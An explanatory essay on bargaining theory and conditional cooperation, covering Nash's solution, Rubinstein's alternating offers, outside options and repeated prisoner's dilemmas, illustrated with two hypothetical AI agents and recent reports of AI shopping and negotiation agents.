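# Bargaining power and conditional cooperation among autonomous agents

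## What bargaining power is and when cooperation is conditional

Bargaining power is the share of the gains from an agreement that a party's position allows it to obtain. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. For most of the subject's history the parties were people, firms or governments, but they can now also be AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for somebody else. Bargaining power affects whether such parties cooperate because much cooperation is conditional. Each side does its part only as long as the other does, so each needs a way to respond when the other stops.

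### Provider and Client

Two hypothetical AI agents, the Provider and the Client, work for different firms. The Provider has computing power, the Client has data, and each lacks what the other has. Together they can produce something worth 100, such as a forecasting model that a buyer will pay 100 for. Neither earns anything alone.

The 100 is their *surplus*, how much more they get in total by agreeing than by not agreeing. The *disagreement point* is what each party receives while they have not agreed, or if they never do. Here it is zero for both. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the same structure with a house sale. The owner will sell for £50,000 or more and the buyer will pay £70,000 or less, so the surplus is £20,000. Each limit is a *reservation value*, the worst terms a party would still accept. Any price between the two leaves both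 better off, and they disagree only about which price to choose.

Suppose a third firm now offers to rent the Provider's machines for 30. This is an *outside option*, something a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good. Negotiation researchers call a party's best outside option its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The Provider will then accept nothing below 30, so the Client can get at most 70.

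An outside offer of 30 does not necessarily increase what the Provider actually receives. If the two agents are equally patient and would have split the 100 evenly, the Provider is already getting 50, so the Client can ignore a threat to leave for 30. But the Provider would accept an outside offer of 60, so the Client has to match it and has no reason to offer much more. Muthoo calls this the outside option principle. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared this principle with a practice they found in economic models, treating outside options as if they were the disagreement point. The principle predicted the outcomes of their experiment comparatively well.

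The right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. If they want to avoid delay, it should reflect the payoffs they receive during the talks. An owner who enjoys living in the house can wait for a better price, and so can a Provider that earns a little from small jobs while the Client's data go stale. (Economists express patience as a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth today.) If the parties instead fear that an outside event will end the talks, the disagreement point should reflect what each would get afterwards. In one of Muthoo's variations, the housing market may pick up, in which case the owner would make £3,000 by selling to somebody else and the buyer £7,000 by buying elsewhere. The two are then bargaining over £10,000, and only prices between £53,000 and £63,000 suit both. *The Nash Bargaining Solution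 in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models both kinds of pressure. As the pressure becomes very small, the outcome in either model approaches the result of the same standard formula for dividing a surplus, provided the formula is applied with the right disagreement point.

*Leverage* is what a party can credibly give, withhold or do that changes the other party's payoff. The Provider's leverage is its computing power and the Client's is its data. Another of Muthoo's examples shows why credibility matters. A thief who has stolen a million dollars meets a policeman who takes bribes. The policeman could have him punished but would earn nothing by reporting him, and the thief knows it. If both are equally impatient, they split the money in half, however severe the penalty. Being able to harm the other side gives a party no leverage if it would lose by doing so, at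 least when the other side knows this.

A party often cannot see how much leverage the other side has. *Perceived leverage* is the leverage it believes the other side has, whether or not that belief is correct. For example, a Client that wrongly believes the Provider has an outside offer of 70 may well concede 70.

Leverage and bargaining power are different, though easily confused. The Client has about as much leverage as possible, because there is no product without its data. But it may still get only 20 of the 100 if it needs money this week and the Provider does not.

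### A deal, its terms and its performance

Arguments about cooperation often treat three separate questions as one: whether there is any deal to make, how the parties divide the gains, and whether each party keeps its word. Bargaining power works differently in each question.

Whether a deal exists depends on the sum of the reservation values. If the Provider could rent out its machines for 70 and the Client could sell its data for 40, they would have 110 apart and only 100 together, so they should not make a deal. For a deal to exist, each side must bring something that the other cannot replace as cheaply elsewhere. Muthoo applies this point to marriage. A spouse with better prospects outside the marriage can get better terms within it, but if both spouses' prospects improve enough, both gain more from a divorce. Parties can also fail to reach a deal that exists. A seller who knows that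 a house is sound cannot prove it by saying so, because the owner of a bad house would say the same, and a cautious buyer may offer less than the seller will accept.

How the parties divide the gains depends on their relative positions, and a weak party can do very badly without cooperation breaking down. Any division of the 100 that gives the Client more than zero leaves it better off than no agreement. Muthoo gives the example of the long-term unemployed, who may accept work at almost any wage, so employers who hire them get most of the gains. Evidence that weak parties get less therefore does not show that stronger parties stop cooperating with them.

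The two sides have to keep their word after they agree, when the leverage that produced the agreement may be gone. Suppose the Client sends its data first. Once the Provider has a copy, the Client has no leverage left unless the two expect to deal again or a third party will enforce the contract.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing money

Game theorists study this last problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the Provider and the Client have agreed to split the 100 equally. Each can do its part properly or cheat. The Provider can skimp on computing, the Client can send old data, and neither can check until it is too late. The table gives the Provider's payoff first and the Client's second.

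| | Client keeps its word | Client cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider keeps its word** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **Provider cheats** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the Client keeps its word, the Provider gets 50 by doing the same and 80 by cheating. If the Client cheats, the Provider gets 0 by working honestly and 20 by cheating. Cheating earns the Provider more in both cases, and the Client faces the same payoffs. Mutual cheating is therefore the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Each player earns 20 in this equilibrium but would earn 50 if both kept their word, so together they lose 60 of a possible 100.

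In a single round, a threat to answer cheating with cheating achieves nothing, because the other side expects cheating anyway. A penalty can make keeping one's word the better choice whatever the other side does. If a court or a platform reliably takes 40 from anyone who cheats, cheating yields 40 instead of 80 against an honest partner and a loss of 20 against a cheat. With these payoffs, any penalty above 30 is enough. A party can also bind itself in advance, for example by leaving a deposit with a third party that it forfeits if it cheats. This is a *commitment*, a binding restriction on one's own later choices that the other party can observe. The Provider's deposit does not stop the Client from cheating, so cooperation requires either that both be bound or that they meet again.

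Two simpler games involve only division. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum, say 100, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who must accept that amount. In the *ultimatum game*, the first player proposes a division and the second may refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. This veto is the second player's only leverage, and it is absent from the dictator game.

The value of the veto depends on whether the recipient would use it. A recipient who cares only about money should take 1 rather than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this will offer 1. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer offers 40 and the recipient refuses anything below 40, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone. That equilibrium rests on a threat that a recipient who cares only about money would not carry out, so the recipient's temper or sense of fairness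 is part of its bargaining power. Experimenters can roughly measure what the veto adds by comparing how much proposers give in the ultimatum game with how much they give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

### Conditional cooperation and its alternatives

*Conditional cooperation* means cooperating only if the other party does, has done or is expected to do so. It is called *direct reciprocity* when two parties each base their cooperation on how the other treated them before. For example, a Provider practises direct reciprocity if it works carefully this month because the Client sent good data last month, and would skimp otherwise. The Provider's leverage is its own future work.

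Parties also cooperate for other reasons. A Provider with goodwill towards the Client works carefully because it values the Client's result for its own sake. A rule-following Provider works carefully because its training or its owner's policy requires it, whatever the Client did last month. If one firm owns both agents and each cares only about the firm's total, the dilemma disappears, because cheating by one agent cuts the total from 100 to 80 and cheating by both cuts it to 40.

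Observers cannot always tell these motives apart. As long as the Client has good data and sends it, the conditional cooperator, the friend, the rule-follower and the colleague all deliver the same careful work. Their behavior differs once the Client starts to cheat or has nothing more to send. A long record of cooperation between two parties that need each other is therefore weak evidence of how either would treat a party it did not need.

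### Agents that already trade

An *LLM agent* is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal by taking actions and sending messages on its own. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can compare prices and then place an order. Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in September 2026, and by late October users had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Firms also use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes. In *Project Deal* (2026), a trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents represented both sides and made 186 deals for 69 employees.

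Leverage already appears in ordinary transactions. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist recounts that Muse offered to phone an Internet provider and ask for its "retention team", in the hope of a lower bill. Retention teams exist to keep customers who might leave, so by the outside option principle the call should work only if the company believes this customer would leave. Retailers also have leverage because they can withhold access to their shops. Amazon blocked Muse in September and promotes its own shopping tools. Walmart admits Muse, but only through a gateway that Walmart built and controls, as Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* explains. Firms made these decisions and the agents had no say in them, but they determine what an agent can offer when it arrives.

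Agents still handle only about 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to a figure from the consultancy Bain & Company cited in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. When the payments company Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 models from 12 laboratories, the agents failed at roughly 43% of them, often by putting the wrong product in the basket, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026). Only 6% of the consumers in PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* would let an agent make a purchase on its own. The norms are also unsettled. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the company has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the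 other side.

### The claim and its rival

One strong view is that cooperation lasts only where each party has something the other values. On this view, a Client whose data lose their value can expect the Provider to stop behaving well eventually, however friendly the messages were. The main rival view is that cooperation can last without leverage, because some agents are disposed to treat a powerless partner decently and others are obliged to by institutional rules.

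Dispositions can affect what agents concede. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of 201 employees. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that the agents with the added instruction accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, even though the instruction gave no one anything new to offer or withhold. This modest result comes from friendly exchanges among colleagues, and it leaves open whether such agents would keep making concessions to a partner that exploited them or had no book to offer.

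The strong view has to require that the Client itself can give, withhold or do the thing the Provider values. Otherwise the view becomes true by definition. If a kind Provider cares about the Client's welfare, that welfare would count as "something the Provider values", and no case of kindness could count against the view. Institutions raise a harder problem. A Client that can sue has leverage as defined above, even though a court supplies it, so a good institution may sustain cooperation by giving leverage to those who have none of their own. Where this happens, the two views differ less than they seem to. They differ most over a party that can neither reward nor punish and has nobody to do so on its behalf.

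## How bargaining theory divides the gains between unequal parties

The Provider and the Client have 100 to divide, and many divisions would leave both better off than no agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash derived a single division from a few general conditions, and in 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived one from how the two sides exchange offers. Before these results, economists had long believed that theory could do little to narrow the possibilities, because the choice among them depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Both results assume that each side knows the other's preferences and circumstances, which is often false in practice.

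### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed conditions that an agreement between two rational parties, "equal in bargaining skill", should meet, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. He did not model the negotiation itself. He measured what each party gets in *utility*, a number that expresses how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another and which gambles it would take.

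One condition is efficiency, which means that the parties do not settle on an agreement if another would be better for both. Symmetry requires that parties in identical positions get the same. The units used to measure utility must not affect the outcome, just as a room is equally warm in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The remaining condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is harder to accept. If the parties would choose an agreement from a set of options, they must still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

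Together the conditions imply that the parties choose the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(x − d₁)(y − d₂),

where x and y are what the two parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each party gains 1 from it. No available agreement can then give gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would single out the point where each party gains 1. The real options are a smaller set that still contains this point, so by the last condition the parties choose it here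 too.

Suppose that without an agreement the Provider would earn 40 from small jobs and the Client would earn nothing. If the Provider gets 60 of the 100, the product of their gains is 20 × 40 = 800. If it gets 80, the product is 40 × 20 = 800. The product is highest, at 30 × 30 = 900, when the Provider gets 70 and the Client gets 30. An easier way to reach the same split is to give each party its disagreement payoff and then halve the surplus, which is now 60. The Provider gets more than twice as much as the Client, although they share the surplus equally.

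This shortcut works because money can pass between the parties and each values it in proportion to the amount. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill did better, because the units are arbitrary, and multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would not change the trade.

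Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Suppose that neither party earns anything without a deal, but the Client is close to insolvency, so its first few units of income matter far more than later ones. If its utility is the square root of the money it gets, the product is largest when the Provider gets about 67 and the Client about 33. The Client contributes as much as before but gets less because it would take a smaller certain sum rather than risk getting nothing.

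The assumption of equal skill can also go. If one drops symmetry, the parties maximise a weighted product,

(x − d₁)ᵃ(y − d₂)¹⁻ᵃ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Each party still gets its disagreement payoff first, but the first party now takes the fraction a of the surplus. With a weight of 0.75 and the same disagreement payoff of 40, the Provider gets 40 plus three quarters of 60, which is 85. The weight by itself explains nothing, however. Somebody who sees a Provider take three quarters of the surplus and concludes that its weight must be 0.75 has only described the result in other words. An explanation has to say where the weight comes from.

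### A disputed axiom

Other reasonable conditions lead to a different solution from Nash's. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of Nash's four axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They required instead that if one party could get more at every level of the other's payoff, that party must not end up with less. The only solution that satisfies their axioms gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

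When the Provider and the Client can divide 100 freely, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each. Now suppose the Client is a public body that may accept no more than 60 for its data. The Nash solution is still 50 each, because an even split is still available and the rule excludes only divisions the parties would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes, because it divides the money in proportion to the most each party could get, which is now 100 for the Provider and 60 for the Client. The Provider gets 62.5 and the Client gets 37.5, which is 12.5 less than it got without the limit, even though its original share was below the limit.

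Intuition does not settle which answer is right. Nash checked a set of axioms against the bargaining process. According to Binmore's (1991) review of the book *Bargaining and Markets*, the axioms are useful to the extent that they predict what rational parties would do in a suitable model of making offers. Binmore adds that Nash never meant his solution as a scheme for fair arbitration.

Each solution has such a model behind it. A model by the economist Hervé Moulin produces the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. In it, the parties first bid for the right to make the opening proposal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), who describe the model in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, question whether this is bargaining in the ordinary sense. The model that supports Nash's solution is much closer to ordinary haggling.

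### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In Rubinstein's model the Provider proposes a division. If the Client accepts, they carry it out. If the Client refuses, a round passes and the Client makes a counter-offer, which the Provider can accept or refuse. There is no last round, and earlier offers do not bind anyone.

Both parties value a gain less if it comes later. Let δ₁ be the Provider's discount factor and δ₂ the Client's. If δ₁ = 0.9, the Provider values 100 in the next round as much as 90 now.

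Almost any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, since each party could insist on its preferred share forever. Rubinstein therefore considered only *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which each party makes only threats that it would want to carry out when the time came. The Provider gets a share x when it makes the offer, and the Client gets a share y when the Client makes the offer.

1. If the Client refuses the Provider's offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to it today. The Provider therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ₂y.
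2. The same reasoning holds when the Client makes the offer, so y = 1 − δ₁x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), and hence x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, the Provider's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. The Client accepts the remaining 29% because waiting a round would get it about 36%, which is worth only 29% now when discounted by 0.8. Swapping the discount factors reduces the Provider's share to 0.1/0.28, or about 36%, even though it still makes the first offer.

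These steps show that one equilibrium exists, but there might be others. Avner Shaked and John Sutton ruled them out with the following argument. Let m be the least that the Provider gets in any equilibrium when it makes the first offer. When the Client makes the offer, the Provider can refuse and get at least m a round later, so the Client can never keep more than 1 − δ₁m. The Client will therefore accept anything worth more to it than δ₂(1 − δ₁m), and the Provider can be sure of at least 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m). So m must be at least (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the Provider cannot get more than this amount, so only one division is possible.

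Impatience weakens a party's bargaining position because it lowers the value of refusing an offer. The Provider has to offer the Client only as much as the Client would gain by refusing, which is little if the Client needs money now. In this equilibrium the Client accepts the first offer, so an outsider would see immediate agreement and might not realise that impatience had determined the terms.

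Making the first offer is also an advantage, but a small one if the rounds are short. When both discount factors are 0.9, the first party to propose gets about 53%. When both are 0.99, it gets just over 50%. Software agents can exchange offers within seconds, so it should hardly matter which of them starts. What continues to matter is how fast each party's valuation falls with time, which economists call its *discount rate*. As the rounds become very short, the Provider's share approaches

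ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the discount rates of the Provider and the Client. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a week, say, and the parties can exchange many offers a day, the Provider gets about 68% whoever starts.

Nash's weighted formula gives the same result if the disagreement point is zero and each party's weight is proportional to its patience (one divided by its discount rate). One could therefore work out the weights before the negotiation starts by measuring each party's discount rate. A firm's discount rate depends on its debts, its cash and how quickly its product goes out of date.

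Other assumptions about the cost of delay produce much more extreme results. Suppose each party pays a fixed sum for every round without agreement, 1 for the Provider and 2 for the Client. The Provider, who makes the first offer, then gets the whole 100. If the costs are swapped, the Provider gets only 1. A small difference in costs can therefore determine who gets almost everything. If the costs are equal, many divisions are possible, and some equilibria involve delay.

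Rubinstein's unique prediction can also disappear in more complicated settings. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties' choices during the talks affect what both earn in the meantime, as a strike or a go-slow would, and found that several equilibria were possible. With three parties who take turns proposing and must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium once the discount factor is at least one half. This result, described in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, limits what the two-party model can predict for a system of many agents. The outcome then depends partly on what the parties expect of one another, which their discount factors do not determine.

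### Outside options and disagreement payoffs

In the example that gave the Provider 70, it earned 40 from small jobs because the two had not agreed. If the 40 is instead a rival offer that it can take only by leaving for good, the Provider no longer gets 70.

Equally and very patient parties would split the 100 evenly without any rival offer. By the outside option principle, a rival offer of 40 therefore changes nothing, and one of 60 gets the Provider exactly 60. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the Provider can get about 60.4 when it makes the proposal itself, because a refusal would delay the Client's 40 by a round. The extra amount vanishes as the rounds become shorter.)

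If 60 is instead the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, the Provider gets that 60 plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 80. The table shows the Provider's share of 100 in each case, assuming the parties are equally patient and the Client gets nothing if they fail to agree.

| How the Provider comes by its other payoff | Other payoff is 40 | Other payoff is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the payoff as long as there is no agreement | 70 | 80 |
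| It gets the payoff only if it chooses to leave for good | 50 | 60 |

The upper row applies to a party with income during the dispute. In a wage negotiation, for example, the disagreement point should be what the workers and the firm each receive during a strike. A strike fund therefore raises the wage directly. A job offer from another firm raises the wage only if it is better than what the two sides would have agreed on without it.

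The upper row also applies if an outside event is likely to end the talks and would leave the Provider with its other payoff. In practice, this risk and the parties' impatience often operate at once. Binmore and colleagues modelled them separately in 1986, and the 1989 survey gives a formula for combining them. Suppose the Provider would get 40 if the talks collapsed, and the chance of collapse in any short period equals the rate at which both parties discount the future. The disagreement payoff is then half of 40, or 20, and the Provider gets that 20 plus half of the remaining 80, for a total of 60. So a rival offer of 40 can benefit the Provider even though it would never choose to take it, as long as an outside event might force it to.

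Economists have often used the upper row where the lower one applies. Binmore and colleagues called this habit naive when they reported their experiment, and Binmore's review says it is seldom appropriate. The practice still survives in the study of labour markets. *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis* (2022) concedes that neither of the usual justifications for Nash's formula fits this practice, but offers a new one for market settings, based on a model in which workers and firms search for partners. This makes some sense, because a worker who loses one employer and must look for another is in a different position from one who already has a definite offer.

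The principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the model above, the Provider can leave only after hearing and refusing the Client's proposal, so the Client always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked examined the case where a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its proposal, as in a quick deal by telephone. The proposing party can then present its proposal as final. In some equilibria the other side believes this and in others it does not, so the model no longer gives a single prediction. The platform's rules might determine which version applies to automated agents.

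### Competition for partners

A rival offer usually comes from someone who competes with the other party, and this competition can leave a party that is easy to replace with almost nothing. Suppose that two Clients have interchangeable data, the Provider can work with only one of them, and either could make a product worth 100 with it. If the first Client asks for 10 of the 100, the second will work for 9, since otherwise it gets nothing. They keep undercutting each other until the Provider has nearly the whole 100. The product still requires the data, but neither Client can hurt the Provider by withholding its own copy, because the other Client can supply the same data.

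How far this goes depends on how the parties meet. Suppose one Client can make a product worth 120 and the other a product worth 100. The table applies three models from the 1989 survey to this case, assuming the parties are very patient.

| How the parties meet | Provider | Better Client | Other Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Clients hear the Provider's offers and bid against each other | 100 | 20 | 0 |
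| The Provider talks to one Client at a time and can switch before making an offer | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The parties meet in random pairs and can buy one another out | 77 | 27 | 17 |

When the Clients bid against each other, the second forces the first to pay as much as the second could. When the Provider talks to one Client at a time, the second makes no difference, because the Provider would gain nothing by breaking off to make an offer to a less valuable partner when it was about to make an offer to the first anyway. In the model with buyouts, even the Client whose data are not needed gets something, because its presence affects what the others can obtain and they will pay it to leave.

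The first row also matches the outside option principle, which predicts that the Provider gets half of what the better Client can make or all of what the other can make, whichever is larger. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, show that this prediction needs the further assumption that the parties' strategies depend only on the present situation. If strategies can also depend on earlier events, the Provider might get anything from 60 to 120 in this example, and the parties might waste time or make the deal with the wrong Client.

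In larger markets where traders meet at random and bargain in pairs, the division of the surplus depends heavily on whether new traders keep arriving. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky studied a market in which new arrivals replace those who make a deal and leave. Each side's share approaches the other side's proportion of the traders, so with 51 Clients and 50 Providers, a Client's share approaches 50/101, slightly less than half. Ken Binmore and Maria Herrero studied a market that nobody enters after the start. With the same initial numbers, the Providers get practically the whole surplus once it is easy to find a partner. One extra Client is enough because the ratio of Clients to Providers rises as pairs leave, until two Clients face one Provider, and every Client bargains with that prospect in mind.

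The Client has the same data, patience and skill in both markets, so nothing about the individual Client explains why its share is nearly half in one and nearly zero in the other. These markets are idealised, though, and real Clients are rarely exact substitutes.

### What the weak party gets

A weak party in these models never does worse by agreeing than by refusing. If a Provider with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the first offer, a Client with a discount factor of 0.5 still gets about 1 of the 100.

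The models guarantee a weak party no more than it would get by refusing. As the weak party becomes more impatient or easier to replace, its share can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, describes an effect that makes the split more equal. In his model, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness may cause the talks to break down. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and therefore less reason to be tough. The basic version leads to an even split, but Rasmusen notes that adding a difference in bargaining strength makes the split unequal.

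"Better than refusing" can also be a low standard. If the stronger party can make refusal worse, for instance by credibly threatening to damage the other's business, the weaker party will accept worse terms and still count as having gained. The theory does not establish that such terms are just, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explicitly set that question aside.

In the final case, the Client's data have lost all their value, so the Provider can make the 100 alone. The disagreement payoffs are 100 and 0, which leaves no surplus to divide. Nash's formula gives the Client nothing, whether the weights are equal or unequal. A Provider that wants only money would keep the 100. One that also cared about the Client would count the Client's welfare in its own utility, and might share the 100 without bargaining. Bargaining theory takes the parties' preferences as given, so it cannot be used to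 predict which kind of Provider the Client will meet.

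## Reciprocity when one party has little to withhold

Bargaining theory assumes that the parties will carry out whatever they agree to, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Provider and the Client would both cheat. If they expect to deal again, each can respond to cheating by withholding its own cooperation in later rounds. This deters the other side only if losing that cooperation would leave it worse off, and a weak Client may have little to withhold that the Provider would miss.

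### How patient each side must be

In the standard notation for a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets T for defecting against a partner who cooperates, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a partner who defects. Most textbook examples use the same four payoffs for both players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) calls a dilemma asymmetric if any of the four differs between the players.

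Suppose both players follow a rule called *grim*, cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever. Player i, with discount factor δ, compares two streams of payoffs.

1. If it keeps cooperating, it gets Rᵢ in every round, which is worth Rᵢ/(1 − δ) in total.
2. If it defects now, it gets Tᵢ once and Pᵢ in every later round, which is worth Tᵢ + δPᵢ/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if Rᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)Tᵢ + δPᵢ, or equivalently if δ ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Pᵢ).

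The numerator is what the player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is what the partner can take away from a defector by defecting too. In the earlier table the payoffs were 80, 50 and 20 for both sides, so each needs a discount factor of at least 30/60, or 0.5. No other rule can sustain full cooperation at a lower discount factor, because no punishment is harsher than mutual defection forever. A player can always get at least P by defecting in every round.

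Now let the Provider be the strong party, with T = 10 and R = 9. Its P depends on how much it needs the Client's good data. The Client has T = 6, R = 5 and P = 1, so it will keep its word at any discount factor above 0.2. But each side has to meet its own threshold, and the Client's dependence does not restrain the Provider. The table shows the Provider's threshold.

| Provider's payoff when both cheat | Discount factor needed if the Client never forgives | Discount factor needed if the Client forgives after one round |
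|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | none below 1 is enough |
| 8.9 | about 0.91 | none below 1 is enough |
| 9 | none below 1 is enough | none below 1 is enough |

When P is 9, the Provider can take 10 once and then get 9 in every later round, the same as it would get by cooperating. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the Provider gains nothing from mutual cooperation. When P is 8.9, it gains 0.1 per round, so only a very patient Provider, with a discount factor of about 0.91 or more, would keep its word. The discount factor can also include the chance that the dealings end. Even a Provider that did not mind waiting would need the dealings to last about eleven rounds on average to reach 0.91.

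The last column matters because agents make mistakes. Under grim, one botched delivery ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving rule, *win-stay lose-shift*, cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round. A single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The defector loses only R − P in one later round, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) reports computer simulations in which grim could not sustain cooperation once players sometimes erred, and cooperation emerged where win-stay lose-shift was an equilibrium. Because a short punishment must do more harm per round than an endless one to deter defection, a weak party may be unable to sustain cooperation with a forgiving rule.

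### Paying for cooperation

A Client whose withdrawal hardly hurts the Provider may still have money to pay it to cooperate. Suppose P = 8.9 and the discount factor is 0.8. Honest cooperation is worth 9/0.2 = 45 to the Provider, and cheating is worth 10 + 0.8 × 8.9/0.2 = 45.6, equivalent to 9.12 a round. If the Client adds 0.12 to the Provider's usual 9 after every round in which the Provider has kept its word, the Provider has no reason to cheat. The Client keeps 4.88 a round, far more than the 1 it gets when both cheat.

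The payment required depends on when the Client pays. If it pays at the start of each round, the Provider can take the payment and cheat anyway, so the Client has to pay 0.15. A Client that forgives after one round has to pay about 0.51, even if it pays after each round. When P is 9, the Client's withdrawal leaves the Provider as well off as mutual cooperation would, but a payment of 0.2 after each round is still enough because the Client can withhold the payment itself.

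These are minimum prices. With a discount factor of 0.8, the Client would keep cooperating and paying at any price up to 3 a round. Any payment from 0.12 to 3 therefore sustains cooperation when P is 8.9, and repetition alone does not determine which payment the parties will choose. A Client with no money and nothing else to offer cannot sustain cooperation this way.

### The folk theorem and the weak party's floor

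The range of possible payments is an instance of a general result, the *folk theorem*. If the players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its *minmax payoff*. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call it the player's reservation value, a term that has a different meaning in bargaining.

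No equilibrium can give the weak party less than its minmax payoff, because a player getting less could switch to its best response in every round and get at least that much. In the example, the Client's minmax payoff is 1, which is what it gets from mutual cheating. As the parties become more patient, the highest payment the Client can be induced to make approaches 4, which would leave it with just over 1.

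This floor depends on what the strong party can do, and it can be very low. If the Provider could also lock the Client out of its own files, and the Client could then get no more than 0.2 a round, its minmax payoff would be 0.2.

Fudenberg and Maskin addressed the problem that a punishment must be one the punisher would actually carry out. In their two-player construction, a deviation triggers a fixed number of rounds in which each player holds down the other's payoff, and the threat of further punishment keeps both players doing so. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma needs only a simpler punishment because, as Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*, mutual defection is already a Nash equilibrium and gives both players their minmax payoff. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition because punishers may have to be rewarded separately for punishing. That is impossible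 if a punisher and an offender have identical payoffs, since any punishment would hurt both equally.

The theorem also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides know, neither can withhold anything after that round, so both cheat in it. Cheating in the second-to-last round then has no further consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even equal payoffs allow very unequal equilibria. In the earlier table, both sides got 50 from honesty and 20 from mutual cheating. If the Client always keeps its word and the Provider openly cheats in every other round, the Provider averages 65 and the Client 25. This is an equilibrium if both are patient enough, because the Client would get only 20 by refusing to go on. Together they earn 90 instead of 100, and the Client bears the whole loss. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible between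 unequal parties, but it is almost no help in predicting how they will share the gains.

### From tit-for-tat to extortion

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran them against one another to find out which rules do well in practice. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Later work found other successful rules, and *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* names two of them, win-stay lose-shift and a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. All three rules are largely cooperative.

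Tit-for-tat matches actions, which matches payoffs only when the two sides are alike. Suppose the Provider's careful work lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the Client's by 10, while the Client's good data lower its own payoff by 2 and raise the Provider's by only 3. If both help in every round, the Provider gains 1 per round and the Client gains 8. For such games, *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) distinguishes equality from fairness, which it defines as keeping the gains in the proportion that mutual cooperation produces. A Provider might well consider 1 to 8 a poor bargain. It also needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to keep cooperating, while the Client needs only 0.2.

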